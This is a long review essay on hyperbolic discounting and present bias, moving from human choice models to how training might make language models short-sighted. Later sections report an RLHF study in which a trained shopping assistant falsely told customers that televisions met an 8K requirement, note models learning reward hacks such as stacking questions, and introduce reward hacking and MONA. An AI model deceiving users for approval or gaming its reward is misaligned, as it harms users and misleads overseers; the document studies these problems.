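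According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory, people think about an event in the far future abstractly, in terms of its purpose and main features. As it approaches, they think about it concretely, in terms of what they will have to do. Trope and Liberman propose that physical distance, social distance and unlikelihood have the same effect as distance in time.

In one of their early experiments, students chose between an interesting but difficult assignment and an easy but dull one. They gave more weight to interest when the work was weeks away and to ease when it was due soon. Here, nearness makes practical details matter more relative to the reasons for doing something, whereas for Socrates it magnifies everything equally. Nearness can therefore make a reward less attractive, as when someone agrees to give a talk in six months and regrets it the week before.

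Kentaro Fujita and colleagues reported in 2006 that people led to think abstractly, for instance about why they do something rather than how, showed a weaker preference for immediate rewards. The reward dates stayed the same, which suggests that how abstractly people think affects their choices separately from delay.

### The cost of resisting

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave temptation a formula in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). They consider a person choosing a menu, meaning the set of options she will face later. The value of a menu A is

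U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over everything on the menu. The function u measures how good an option is by her calm judgement, and v measures how tempting it is. She picks the option with the highest sum of the two, then pays a cost equal to the temptation of the most tempting option minus the temptation of the one she picked.

Suppose fish has u = 10 and v = 2, and a burger has u = 6 and v = 5. From a menu with both, she picks the fish, because its u + v is 12 and the burger's is 11. The menu is worth 12 − 5 = 7 to her, since 5 is the highest v on it. A menu with only fish is worth 12 − 2 = 10, so she would give up as much as 3 points to remove the burger, even though she wouldn't order it. If the smell of the grill raises the burger's v to 7, she orders the burger, and the menu is worth 13 − 7 = 6.

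This separates the theory from Laibson's model, in which a consumer who knows she will resist has no reason to pay for commitment. It also distinguishes temptation from a preference reversal. The woman can rank menus the same way every day and foresee exactly what she will order, so she is consistent over time and a money pump cannot exploit her. Once the burger is off the menu, she no longer needs self-control to resist it. The formula does not explain why a smell should raise v, which requires something like Loewenstein's account.

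### What stands out in a comparison

Two other economic models rely on attention rather than appetite. *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice* (Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl, 2013) assumes that people put more weight on a consequence the more their options differ on it. In choices over time, each date counts as a separate consequence. Its weight is g(Δ), where Δ is the gap between the best and worst that the options offer on that date, and g rises with Δ.

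Suppose a workout takes away 10 points of comfort today and adds 0.2 points of health on each of the next 100 days, 20 points in all. With the simplest weight, g(Δ) = Δ, each gain or loss is multiplied by its own size. Today's loss then counts for 10 × 10 = 100, and all the benefits together count for 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. The person skips the workout even though she doesn't discount the future. If she decides on 100 daily workouts together, their benefits overlap and reach 20 points on day 101, so she commits to the whole programme. But the model doesn't produce a reversal between a single $60 payment and a single $100 payment, because delaying both equally doesn't change the difference between the options on either payment date.

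*Salience and Consumer Choice* (Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, 2013) models a buyer who compares each feature of an option with the average across the options. In one example, a $20 bottle of wine looks expensive beside a $10 bottle in a shop, so the buyer thinks about price and takes the cheaper one. In a restaurant that charges $60 and $50 for the same bottles, the $10 difference looks small, so the buyer chooses based on quality.

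Their measure of how much a value a stands out from the average ā can be |a − ā| / (a + ā). If we treat delay as a feature like price, this rule can produce a preference reversal. For $60 now against $100 in 10 days, the delay of the $60 scores 1 and its amount scores only 0.14. Add 30 days to both, and the delay scores 0.08 while the amount still scores 0.14, so attention shifts from the delay, which favors the $60, to the amount, which favors the $100. This is only an illustration, because the wine model concerns price and quality, but it shows that comparing numbers can produce a reversal without any appetite or discount function.

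In both models, attention depends on the available options. Neither includes the effect of a smell or of a message in capital letters, so they cover only part of what people ordinarily mean by vividness.

### Imagining the later reward

Vividness can also make people more patient. Jan Peters and Christian Büchel (2010) offered people €20 now or a larger sum later. On some trials the screen also named an event, such as a holiday, that the person had planned for around that later date. People chose the later sum more often on those trials, and the effect was larger in those who reported stronger imagery. Psychologists call imagining one's own future in detail "episodic future thinking", and many later experiments have found that it reduces discounting.

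It is less clear how much of the effect is due to vividness. A reminder of a holiday also suggests a use for the money, which is a good reason to want it at that time. Jillian Rung and Gregory Madden found in 2018 that people could often guess what such experiments were meant to show, so some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The content of the image also matters. In a 2013 experiment by Lei Liu and colleagues, imagining pleasant future events made people more patient, while imagining unpleasant ones made them less so.

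These results differ from Mischel's, in which children who thought about the treats gave in almost at once. This is plausibly because picturing a marshmallow creates an appetite that the lesser treat can satisfy immediately, whereas picturing a holiday in Paris creates no desire that €20 today would satisfy. If so, the effect of a vivid image depends on which option can satisfy the desire it creates. This would also be consistent with construal level theory, in which concrete detail favours the near option, because here the detail belongs to the distant one.

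### Values that depend on context

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory treats the situation as part of a value, whereas the earlier accounts treat it as something that distorts or adds to values a person already has. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, illustrates the theory with a friend's smile. The smile activates the brain's reward centre, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke. After enough repetitions, these thoughts form a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in similar contexts.

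Pope and Turner describe how a baby might come to value juice. Sugar on the tongue triggers a reward, so the baby first learns to reach for a juice pouch in front of it. Later, once it has some sense of what is in the room, it learns to turn round for a pouch behind it. They call this learned influence on the baby's decisions a shard, and it is strongest in situations like those that produced the earlier rewards. When several shards are active, each makes some plans more likely to be chosen and others less likely.

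On this theory, a shopper who avoids the sweets aisle is behaving sensibly. Seeing the sweets would activate a shard that is inactive elsewhere in the shop, and shards capable of planning can steer her away from the aisle. Similarly, someone who has just eaten may choose fruit for next week's snack even though they know they will want chocolate then.

Shard theory explains discounting only in outline. Pope and Turner consider people who choose $500 over $505 in one situation and $505 in another, which a constant discount rate cannot explain. They suggest that short-term opportunities activate different shards from long-term ones, but say they have no satisfying explanation of why. They also suspect that hyperbolic discounting may describe the pattern of people's choices without being the process that produces them. If they are right, Evans and colleagues' program for inferring preferences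 from behaviour starts from the wrong model.

The way rats respond to salt is difficult for the theory to explain. Rats short of salt are drawn to a cue for intensely salty water, even when that water has only ever disgusted them. A value built from past rewards shouldn't produce this response, but a bodily state that directly changes what the animal wants could, as Loewenstein's account allows. Context-dependence is also weak evidence for shards in particular, because any neural network trained with rewards can learn to respond differently in different contexts.

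Udell and Noosphere89 define shards to include computations in artificial networks as well as biological ones. On this view, an AI agent that was often rewarded in training for making failing tests pass might have a shard that favors quick fixes and is activated by a failing test. Experiments would be needed to tell whether any particular agent has one.

### The fixed-payoff prediction

A pure discount function predicts the same choice whenever the amounts and dates are the same. If someone switches from the larger-later option to the smaller-sooner one because a cover comes off a plate, the function is at best an incomplete explanation. The accounts make different predictions for this test and for the front-end delay.

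| Account | Only vividness changes | Only a front-end delay is added |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounting | No change | No change |
| Hyperbolic discounting | No change | Can switch to larger-later |
| Visceral factors | Changes if the cue stirs an appetite | Can switch if the appetite will have passed |
| Construal level | Changes if people think more concretely or abstractly | Can switch, in either direction |
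| Temptation costs | Changes if the cue raises v | No switch unless u or v changes |
| Focusing | No change | No change for two single rewards |
| Shards | Changes if the cue activates a different shard | Not specified |

The test works only if the cue adds no information. Someone who smells cookies from a shop also learns that the shop is open, and a child who can see a treat may be more sure that it exists. The experimenter should also repeat the test with two rewards that arrive at the same time. If the cue increases the appeal of the vivid reward just as much in that case, it has a general effect on choice and has not made anyone more short-sighted.

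A discount function could still describe the choice if the smell raises the amount A or the discount rate k, but then amount and date would no longer be enough to predict it. The accounts based on appetite predict that, with amount and date fixed and no new information, people will take a tempting near reward more often when they can see it and wait longer when they can't.

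## When hyperbolic choices come from uncertainty or error

A chooser can produce a hyperbolic pattern of choices while giving every date the same weight. Delay often adds a risk that the reward will never arrive, makes its value harder to estimate, or makes the options harder to compare arithmetically. The remedy depends on which of these causes the pattern. A guarantee, better information or a calculator might make such a chooser patient, but none of them would remove a true present bias.

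### A reward that may never arrive

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may eat them first. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per day that the crows come, given that they haven't come yet. If λ is constant and known, the berries survive D days with probability e^(−λD), so a bird that cares only about expected food will discount exponentially.

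Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered a hazard rate that is constant but unknown. Suppose the bird thinks low rates are likelier than high ones, and its belief follows an exponential distribution with average k. The density of each possible rate is then (1/k) e^(−λ/k). To get the overall chance of survival, we multiply the chance at each rate by the density of that rate and add up the results, with the integrals running from zero to infinity:

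∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λD) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + D)) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + D) = 1 / (1 + kD).

This is the hyperbolic discount function, even though the bird has no preference for early food. A different prior belief would give a different curve, but any spread of possible hazard rates makes the discount rate fall with delay, because surviving for a long time is evidence of a low hazard. If k is 0.1 a day, the bird expects a hazard of 0.1 a day at the start but only 0.025 for berries that have lasted 30 days.

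Suppose an agent holds a claim on a small firm. It can cash the claim for $60 on day 30 or $100 on day 40, but the claim becomes worthless if the firm fails first. With k at 0.1, its answers on day 0 match those of the hyperbolic agent that faced the same amounts and delays. It values the two options at $15 and $20, so it plans to wait, but it would take $60 today over $100 in 10 days.

On day 30, a hyperbolic discounter would change its plan and take the $60. Sozou's agent has learned that the firm survived for 30 days, which makes survival for another 10 days more likely. It now puts that chance at 0.8, so it values the $100 at $80 and waits as planned.

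Halevy (2005) proved in *Diminishing Impatience* that a person who updates their beliefs correctly and has a constant rate of time preference is time consistent, whatever the hazard. Dasgupta and Maskin go further and claim that Sozou's agent should become more determined to wait as time passes. The example supports Halevy's milder conclusion. Both options are worth four times as much on day 30 as on day 0, so the ratio between them hasn't changed.

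Learning can still justify a change of plan if the agent learns something besides its own firm's survival. Suppose the agent also watched three firms of the same kind fail after 10 days each. Its estimate of the hazard rises, and the chance that its own firm lasts from day 30 to day 40 drops to 0.59, so the $100 is worth less than the $60. An observer who saw only the plan and the final choice would record a preference reversal, but new information caused the switch.

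Sometimes the only new information is that nothing has happened yet. In Dasgupta and Maskin's own model, the bird is unsure when the fruit will ripen. Suppose raspberries worth 60 should ripen on day 20 and blackberries worth 85 on day 28, each has a 3 per cent chance of ripening on any earlier day, and the crows' hazard rate is 0.08. At the start the raspberries are worth about 23 and the blackberries about 30, so the bird watches the blackberries. If neither has ripened before day 20, the values are 60 and 56, and the bird does better by switching to the raspberries. By then much of the chance of an early meal has gone, and that chance had added more to the value of the blackberries because they are the larger reward.

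Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that animals evolved urges that switch in this way. If so, they would mislead an animal in a laboratory, where the delays are fixed, and the animal might learn to resist the urges by committing itself in advance.

Doubt about payment can fully explain people's answers only if they have a lot of it. Thaler's subjects wanted $30 in three months in place of $15 now. If they had no time preference and valued money in proportion to its amount, they must have thought they had only a 50% chance of getting the later payment. Halevy replies that uncertainty can shape behaviour without people consciously acknowledging it. That is possible, but it makes the explanation harder to test.

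### Forecasts that get worse with distance

A reward that is certain to arrive can still be hard to value in advance. Laibson, whose quasi-hyperbolic function made present bias a standard part of economics, later helped develop an explanation of hyperbolic choices that doesn't assume present bias. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models agents who are perfectly patient but cannot foresee the future clearly.

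The agent imagines a future reward and arrives at a forecast, s, which equals the true value plus a random error. The errors average zero, but their variance grows in proportion to the delay and equals σ²D. The agent also knows from experience that rewards of this kind have an average value of μ (mu) and a variance of v. A good statistician would not take the forecast at face value, since an unusually high forecast is probably too high. The best estimate is

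μ + w(s − μ), where w = v / (v + σ²D) = 1 / (1 + αD) and α = σ² / v.

The weight w has the form of a hyperbolic discount function, with α in place of k. Gabaix and Laibson call it an "as-if" discount function because the agent trusts its forecasts of later rewards less, even though it cares about those rewards just as much.

Suppose the average reward is 0, v is 2,500 and σ² is 250 a day. At a delay of 10 days, the error variance is also 2,500, so w is one half. Agents considering a reward truly worth 100 will forecast 100 on average, then shrink their estimates to an average of 50. They know the exact value of an immediate reward of 60, and about 66 per cent of them take it. If both rewards are delayed by another 30 days, the average estimates are 15 for the smaller reward and 20 for the larger, and only 43 per cent choose the smaller one. The model thus produces the typical reversal, but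 as a change in how often agents choose the smaller reward.

Estimates shrink towards the average, which need not be zero. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a distant pothole. Swerving does 2 points of harm and hitting the hole does 4, but most potholes do about 1, and this one is hard to make out. With their numbers, the average driver estimates the harm at 1.3, stays on course and hits the hole. The same shrinkage can make a mediocre reward look better from far away. If rewards of its kind are usually worth 1, a reward worth 0.5 seems more valuable the further away it is.

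The shape of the discount curve depends on how the agent's error grows with delay. If the agent estimates present rewards accurately and all future rewards with the same amount of noise, it weights them like a quasi-hyperbolic agent with δ = 1. A β below 1 can therefore come from poor foresight alone.

Better forecasters should look more patient. An agent that averaged four independent forecasts would cut the error variance to a quarter. Its average estimate of the 100 would be 80, and it would usually wait. Gabaix and Laibson cite several findings that fit:

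- People with higher scores on intelligence tests tend to discount less.
- Monkeys acted as if they discounted by 10 per cent a second in an abstract computer task, but showed very little discounting when the same choice took the form of foraging.
- People who had an hour to think before dividing a task between now and later chose more patiently.

Explanations other than the model could also account for these findings. A clever person is less likely to make a mistake in arithmetic, and an appetite may pass during an hour's delay.

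The model's prediction about commitment is more distinctive. The agent never wants to remove an option, because its later forecast will be better than its earlier one, and committing would mean acting on the worse forecast. Gabaix and Laibson point out that markets offer few products whose only purpose is commitment, and that most experiments find weak demand for commitment and little willingness to pay for it. But a naive hyperbolic discounter doesn't want commitment either, because it doesn't expect to change its mind. The pigeons that Rachlin and Green studied are evidence against poor foresight as a complete explanation, because they had plenty of experience with the grain and still gave up the chance to take the smaller amount.

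An agent that ignores a later cost because it underestimated that cost has failed at planning, even if its choices fit a hyperbolic discount curve perfectly. Gabaix and Laibson accept that true present bias may exist alongside such failures.

### Mistakes in the sum

Valuing a delayed payment also involves a calculation, which people may get wrong. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested this by removing the delay and keeping the calculation.

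In the main experiment, 500 people completed lists of choices between a fixed later payment, such as $50 in a year, and an earlier payment that fell by $2 from row to row. The row where a person switched showed how much earlier money the later payment was worth to them. The delays ran from a week to seven years. The same people also valued "atemporal mirrors" of these payments, in which a cut of 4 per cent replaced each month of delay. For example, instead of $42 in 12 months, they valued $42 "shrunk" 12 times, with any payment made immediately. The correct value is $25.73, however patient the person is, and a wrong answer could cost them real money.

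The participants still produced the hyperbolic pattern. They undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times. If we treat each cut as a month, their implied annual discount rate fell by about 5 percentage points for every extra year, compared with nearly 6 points for real delays. Enke and colleagues calculate that the decline was 86 per cent as strong in the mirrors as with real delays. When they fitted the quasi-hyperbolic function to the mirror answers, they got a δ of 0.96, which is correct, and a β of 0.85, which would normally be interpreted as present bias. People's answers in the two tasks also had a correlation of 0.34 after allowing for the length of the delay.

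Enke and colleagues think people respond too little to differences in delay. Suppose someone discounts by 4 per cent a month but treats every delay as halfway between its true length and 12 months. They treat one month as 6.5 months, so they value $100 due in a month at $77 instead of $96. They treat three years as two, so they value $100 due in three years at $38 instead of $23. They seem very impatient over a month and fairly patient over three years, though their underlying discount rate is constant.

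Three further experiments looked for signs of such errors:

- 645 people made hypothetical choices about delayed money and said how certain they were of each valuation. They expressed some doubt about 75 per cent of their decisions and gave a different answer on 60 per cent of repeated questions.
- 500 people chose between real food-delivery vouchers, each usable for only a week, with delays of up to a year. Doubt and inconsistency again went with a more hyperbolic pattern.
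- 302 people had 25 seconds to answer questions in which either the amounts or the dates appeared as arithmetic, so that $40 became (4×8/2) + (8×9/2) − 12. Average doubt rose from 22 to 35 per cent, and the choices became more hyperbolic.

The discount rate fell only a tenth as much in decisions with no sign of doubt or inconsistency as in the rest. Enke and colleagues conclude that errors cause at least 90 per cent of the fall. The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion, because a real conflict of preferences could also produce doubt and inconsistency. Someone torn between spending now and saving for later might well feel unsure and answer differently the second time.

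The choices in Enke and colleagues' experiments did show some present bias that errors don't explain, but much less than the shape of the discount curve suggested. Adding a front-end delay to both payments lowered the implied annual discount rate by 3 to 4 percentage points in all three experiments that used ordinary delays, but raised it by nearly 4 points in the mirrors. Doubt did not predict the size of the effect, and making the arithmetic harder did not increase it. This makes sense if the errors concern the gap between the payments, which a front-end delay leaves unchanged.

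### Objections to the mirrors

The main criticism so far concerns an earlier study with the same design. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024), participants showed the same biases when valuing lotteries, such as a 10 per cent chance of $25, and riskless mirrors, such as 10 per cent of $25 for certain. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that the similarity came from the 75 per cent of participants who had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. Banki and colleagues blame these mistakes on a confusing design.

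Oprea (2025) argued in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the original result still holds in the remaining quarter using the average answer instead of the median. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, adds that the paper never discusses exactly how complexity would produce these particular biases.

A similar worry applies to delays, though the reanalysis did not cover them. Suppose a third of participants pick a row at random from a list that runs from $2 to $50, and the others answer perfectly. The correct value of $50 shrunk once is $48, but the average answer will be about $41. For $50 shrunk 84 times, the correct value is $1.62, but the average will be nearly $10. Careless clicking alone would make people seem to undervalue the first and overvalue the second, and the same people would probably click carelessly when the delays were real. Their carelessness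 would still undermine the usual reading of hyperbolic data, but we would learn little about how an attentive person weighs the future.

The delayed payments in the main experiment were also hypothetical, while the mirrors paid real money. But using hypothetical payments let Enke and colleagues tell participants to assume that every payment was certain. The hyperbolic pattern appeared anyway, which makes Sozou's explanation less plausible for these answers. Gabaix and Laibson's model doesn't easily explain the mirror results either, because a payment made today requires no forecast of the future. None of these experiments shows that arithmetic explains the behaviour of pigeons or of children waiting for marshmallows, who had no calculations to do.

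### Evidence that would identify a true present bias

Each explanation predicts a different set of results when an experimenter removes a risk, improves a forecast or simplifies a calculation. In the table, "the pattern" means a discount rate that falls as the delay grows.

| Test | True present bias | Unknown hazard | Noisy forecasts | Errors in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee both rewards | Pattern stays | Pattern goes | Pattern stays | Pattern stays |
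| Make the later outcome easier to foresee | Pattern stays | Pattern stays | Pattern weakens | Pattern stays |
| Replace the delays with equivalent cuts | Pattern goes | Pattern goes | Pattern goes | Pattern stays |
| Add a front-end delay, at one sitting | Can switch to larger-later | Can switch to larger-later | Can switch to larger-later | No systematic switch |
| Ask again when the smaller reward is due, with no outside news | Can switch to smaller-sooner | Keeps to the plan | Can switch to smaller-sooner | No systematic switch |
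| Offer commitment after long experience | Wants it | Doesn't want it | Doesn't want it | Doesn't want it |

Risk is the easiest to check, because an experimenter can ask people how likely they think they are to be paid. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* divides Sozou's hypothesis into two assumptions: people's estimate of the chance of payment falls hyperbolically with delay, and they value a reward at its amount multiplied by that chance. Either could be false while the other is true. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) likewise treat doubt about a promise as an addition to pure time preference, which would remain even if everyone believed that payment was guaranteed. A promise on a screen may not be enough to convince them.

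Present bias and noisy forecasts are harder to separate, since both can produce a reversal when the smaller reward comes due. Gabaix and Laibson recommend watching how choices change as the chooser gains experience. A poor forecaster should become more patient as its forecasts improve, whereas a present-biased chooser should keep reversing, learn to expect it and start to want commitment, as when someone deletes a chess game from their tablet. Wanting commitment is not conclusive evidence by itself, because confused participants sometimes appear to ask for it too.

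The strongest evidence of present bias would therefore come from a chooser that knows both rewards well, has no reason to doubt them and can compare them easily, yet still switches to the smaller reward when it is immediate and gives something up beforehand to prevent that switch. These tests require only choices, so they also apply to a language model. The experimenter can state in the context that the rewards are guaranteed and include the completed arithmetic. Providing experience takes more care, because the context must include a record of earlier rounds.

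## Where short-sightedness could enter in training

A language model has no appetite and does not wait for anything, so any short-sightedness in its choices must come from its training or its context. Each stage of training could produce a different pattern, whether steady impatience, a preference reversal, or a myopic habit unrelated to how the model weighs time.

### Text written by impatient people

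The text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, includes accounts of people who regret spending their savings. It probably also includes research on such people, including the questions that experimenters now put to models. Other text, such as pension advice, recommends waiting. A model that continues text in the voice of a typical shopper might therefore show both impatience and preference reversals, while the same model in the voice of an adviser might show neither. This is an inference from what the text contains, and testing it would require removing the relevant text and training a large model again.

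A model that faithfully imitated many people could look hyperbolic when it priced delayed money but show no reversal when it chose between payments. Suppose half the writers it imitates discount exponentially with δ at 0.8 a day and half with δ at 0.99. The average of their valuations looks hyperbolic, as with the two-part decision-maker described earlier. But if they choose between $60 and $100 ten days later, half take the $60 and half wait, however far off the $60 is.

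Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a small network, with about 10 million weights, on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. Multiplying an amount by a fraction gives the expected value of a simple gamble or the present value of a delayed payment. The training data contained no ordinary language, so it described no people or choices.

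The researchers then froze the network's weights and gave it the problems from earlier human experiments, written as arithmetic with a constant discount rate. For each problem they recorded the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a network uses to represent its input, and used them in a regression to predict how often people chose each option. In two datasets of choices between sooner and later payments, the embeddings explained 68 and 96 per cent of the variance. A hyperbolic function fitted to the same choices explained 53 and 36 per cent, and embeddings from an untrained network explained 11 and 21 per cent.

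Zhu and colleagues also reduced the embeddings for delays of 0 to 30 days to a single dimension, and the resulting values lay close to a hyperbola with k = 0.08, within the typical human range of 0.01 to 0.1. The embeddings for long delays were more similar to one another than those for short delays. This distortion was clearest when numbers appeared in the training data as often as they do in everyday life, where small amounts are much more common than large ones. A human-like curve could therefore come from the way a network represents numbers, even if its training data contains no impatient text to copy. This fits Enke and colleagues' finding that people produce the curve even when the task involves only arithmetic.

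The percentages are less impressive than they look, because the regression could draw on hundreds of numbers per problem, whereas a hyperbola has very few parameters. A network trained on equations with the answers removed and the signs scrambled still explained 61 and 80 per cent, so much of the fit did not depend on learning to calculate. Zhu and colleagues also treat 0.85 a year and 0.99 a day as the same discount factor, though 0.99 a day leaves less than 3 per cent of a reward's value after a year. If they used both figures in their inputs, the inputs already included steeper discounting for short delays than for long ones.

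More importantly, the choices came from a regression fitted to human data, not from the small network. A model can contain the information needed to predict impatient people's choices without choosing as they do. Zhu and colleagues found this with Llama 3, a general language model with 70 billion weights. Its embeddings explained 67 and 98 per cent of the variance in human choices, but the choices it made when given the problems as text explained only 4 and 3 per cent.

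### The discount factor and the episode

In reinforcement learning, one complete attempt at a task is an episode. The training tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of the episode's rewards with later ones scaled down:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) plays the same role as δ in the exponential function, with delay counted in steps. Engineers usually choose its value for practical reasons, since a γ below 1 helps keep learning stable. Rewards much more than 1 / (1 − γ) steps away have little influence, so a γ of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps.

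Suppose the billing agent can earn 10 points now for the patch or 15 points 100 steps later for the rebuild. With γ at 0.99, the rebuild is worth 5.5 points now, so training favours the patch. With γ at 0.999, it is worth 13.6, so training favours the rebuild. Discounting with a fixed γ is exponential, so it can produce severe impatience but not preference reversals. γ also doesn't translate into a rate per day, because an overnight pause takes no steps and twenty quick commands take twenty.

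A low γ can also discourage an agent from gathering information. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) analyse a choice between a safe option that always gives the same reward and a risky one that gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. One try reveals which. Suppose the safe option gives 0.6 and the risky one has a 20 per cent chance of being good. Trying the risky option once loses 0.4 on average. With γ at 0.9, the expected later gains are worth 0.72, so the agent should try it. With γ at 0.5, they are worth only 0.08, so it should take the safe option. An agent trained with a low γ might edit code without first reading the documentation, which would look like a planning failure.

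When a training episode ends matters as much as the discount factor γ. If the billing agent's episodes end when the tests pass, the week-four invoices don't count toward the return, even if γ is 1. Training then neither penalizes a patch that breaks later nor rewards the rebuild. This should lead to myopic choices, but not to steady discounting or preference reversals. The agent may still wait patiently for any reward that arrives before the cut-off.

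A cut-off that moves with the agent can make its preferences inconsistent, but the agent becomes more patient as the rewards approach, which is the opposite of a preference reversal. Suppose training counts only rewards in the agent's next 20 steps, and the agent must choose between a reward of 60 and a reward of 100 that comes ten steps later. Fifteen steps before the 60, only the 60 falls inside this window, so the agent prefers it. Five steps before the 60, both rewards fall inside it, so the agent prefers the 100.

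Even with a long episode and a high γ, it is hard to tell which of several hundred actions contributed to the final result, which is known as the credit assignment problem. A common remedy is to add small rewards for steps that look useful, such as opening the right file. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) reports that such rewards can lead a language model to pursue short-term gains over finishing the task, because they are based on people's guesses about what a good step looks like. This behavior comes from badly chosen rewards, and a patient agent would have collected them too.

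### Hyperbolic discounting from exponential learners

Standard methods estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus γ times the value of what follows. This shortcut, the Bellman equation, needs every step of delay to remove the same proportion of value, so it cannot handle a hyperbola directly. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, got round the problem by training one network to estimate values for many different γs at once and then combining them. With the integral running from 0 to 1,

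1 / (1 + kt) = ∫ w(γ) γ^t dγ, where w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1).

If k is 1, every γ between 0 and 1 has the same weight, so the average of γ is 1/2, the average of γ² is 1/3, and the average of γ^t is 1 / (1 + t). Each γ corresponds to one constant hazard rate, so this is Sozou's average over unknown hazards in another notation. In practice, the program replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of γs.

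Fedus and colleagues tested the method in Pathworld, where an agent picks one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. The agent risks dying at every step, and the risk is unknown and changes from one attempt to the next. The hyperbolic agent estimated the paths' values almost exactly, with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.57 for agents with a single γ. The agent with the best single γ, 0.975, still picked the right path, but its estimates were wrong and could have misled it on another set of paths. For example, it would value a reward of 10 at the end of 100 steps at 0.8, when the true value is 1.7.

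A hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard agent on 14 of 19 Atari games. But a version that learned over many time horizons and then chose actions using a single discount factor, γ, did about as well. The benefit seems to have come from what the network learned by predicting at several time scales, and choosing actions hyperbolically added nothing measurable.

An agent that applies the same hyperbolic discount curve afresh at every step is the clearest case in which we would expect training to lead to a preference reversal. It can plan to wait for a later reward and then take the nearer one. Sozou's agent, which learns from surviving, would keep to its plan. Pathworld could not show this difference because its agent decides only once. Most reinforcement learning uses a single discount factor γ, so this route to reversal exists mainly for agents built to discount hyperbolically.

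*Why wait?* explains when a designer might have reason to do that. Tannira and Bettencourt derive one rule for many fields, which is to wait while the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate and collect the reward when the two are equal. As in Sozou's model, the best discount rate falls with delay if the hazard is uncertain, and the narrower the spread of possible hazards, the closer discounting comes to exponential. An engineer who doesn't know how often an agent's runs will be cut short faces this kind of uncertainty. The paper does not derive the extra weight on immediate rewards that β represents.

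The rule also shows how inferring preferences from behaviour can mislead. Suppose a reward grows by one point per step and the agent discounts at a constant 5 per cent. It will wait from step 15 to step 20, because the reward grows by a third, but not from step 20 to step 25, when it grows by only a quarter. Tannira and Bettencourt present this as a preference reversal, but it isn't one in the sense used here, because the amounts have changed and the agent stops when it planned to.

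### Ratings of single replies

Companies also train assistants on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same message, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write replies that score well. The rater usually judges a reply before anyone has acted on it. *Position* (2026) argues that such labels overvalue agreement and immediate comfort at the expense of a user's longer-term well-being, and *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) adds that an instant judgement can mislead when a reply's consequences come later. Neither paper tests its argument.

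The most direct evidence comes from *RLHS* by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), who trained shopping assistants that could see the features of three products, while the customer, simulated by a larger model, could not. When the customer rated the assistant straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of the purchases fell below zero, so the customer would have been better off buying nothing. One assistant had learned to say that two televisions met the customer's demand for 8K resolution when neither did. In a second version, the customer learned whether the product met the requirement before rating the assistant, and both satisfaction and real value rose.

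Liang and colleagues then ran the comparison with 200 people. Ratings were on a 1-to-5 scale, and a purchase could score from −1 to 1.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted it | 64% | 23% |

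This is good evidence that the timing of a rating can teach an assistant to trade a user's later interests for approval now, but not that the assistant discounts the future. The immediate rater went wrong because the outcome was hidden, and hiding it for a minute would have had the same effect as hiding it for a year. Liang and colleagues did not ask the trained assistants to choose between rewards available at different times, so it remains an inference that rating single replies makes a model itself impatient. Even if it does, it doesn't follow that the model's preferences would reverse over time.

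Scoring whole conversations addresses part of the problem. In the simulated five-turn conversations of *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025), optimizing each reply separately could make the whole conversation worse. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method by Shani and colleagues that learns from preferences between entire conversations. It beat ordinary RLHF on tasks such as tutoring, where a good early question improves later turns. But scoring over more turns doesn't fix a faulty reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model trained over several turns still learned tricks such as stacking up questions, and its reward kept rising after its results on a separate evaluation had begun to fall.

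Harm to users is also weak evidence about how an assistant was trained. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) calls current assistants "short-sighted collaborators" and reports randomized trials with 1,222 people. AI help improved their work at first, but without it they did worse and gave up more often. The trials didn't compare ways of training the assistant, and an assistant trained for long-term results might have had the same effect if users asked it only for answers.

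### A short horizon by design

Designers sometimes want an agent to have a short horizon. An agent that cares about later rewards has a reason to use its early actions to make its later ones score better, including in ways its designers would reject. Earning a high reward in such ways is called reward hacking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) to remove the incentive for hacks that need several steps.

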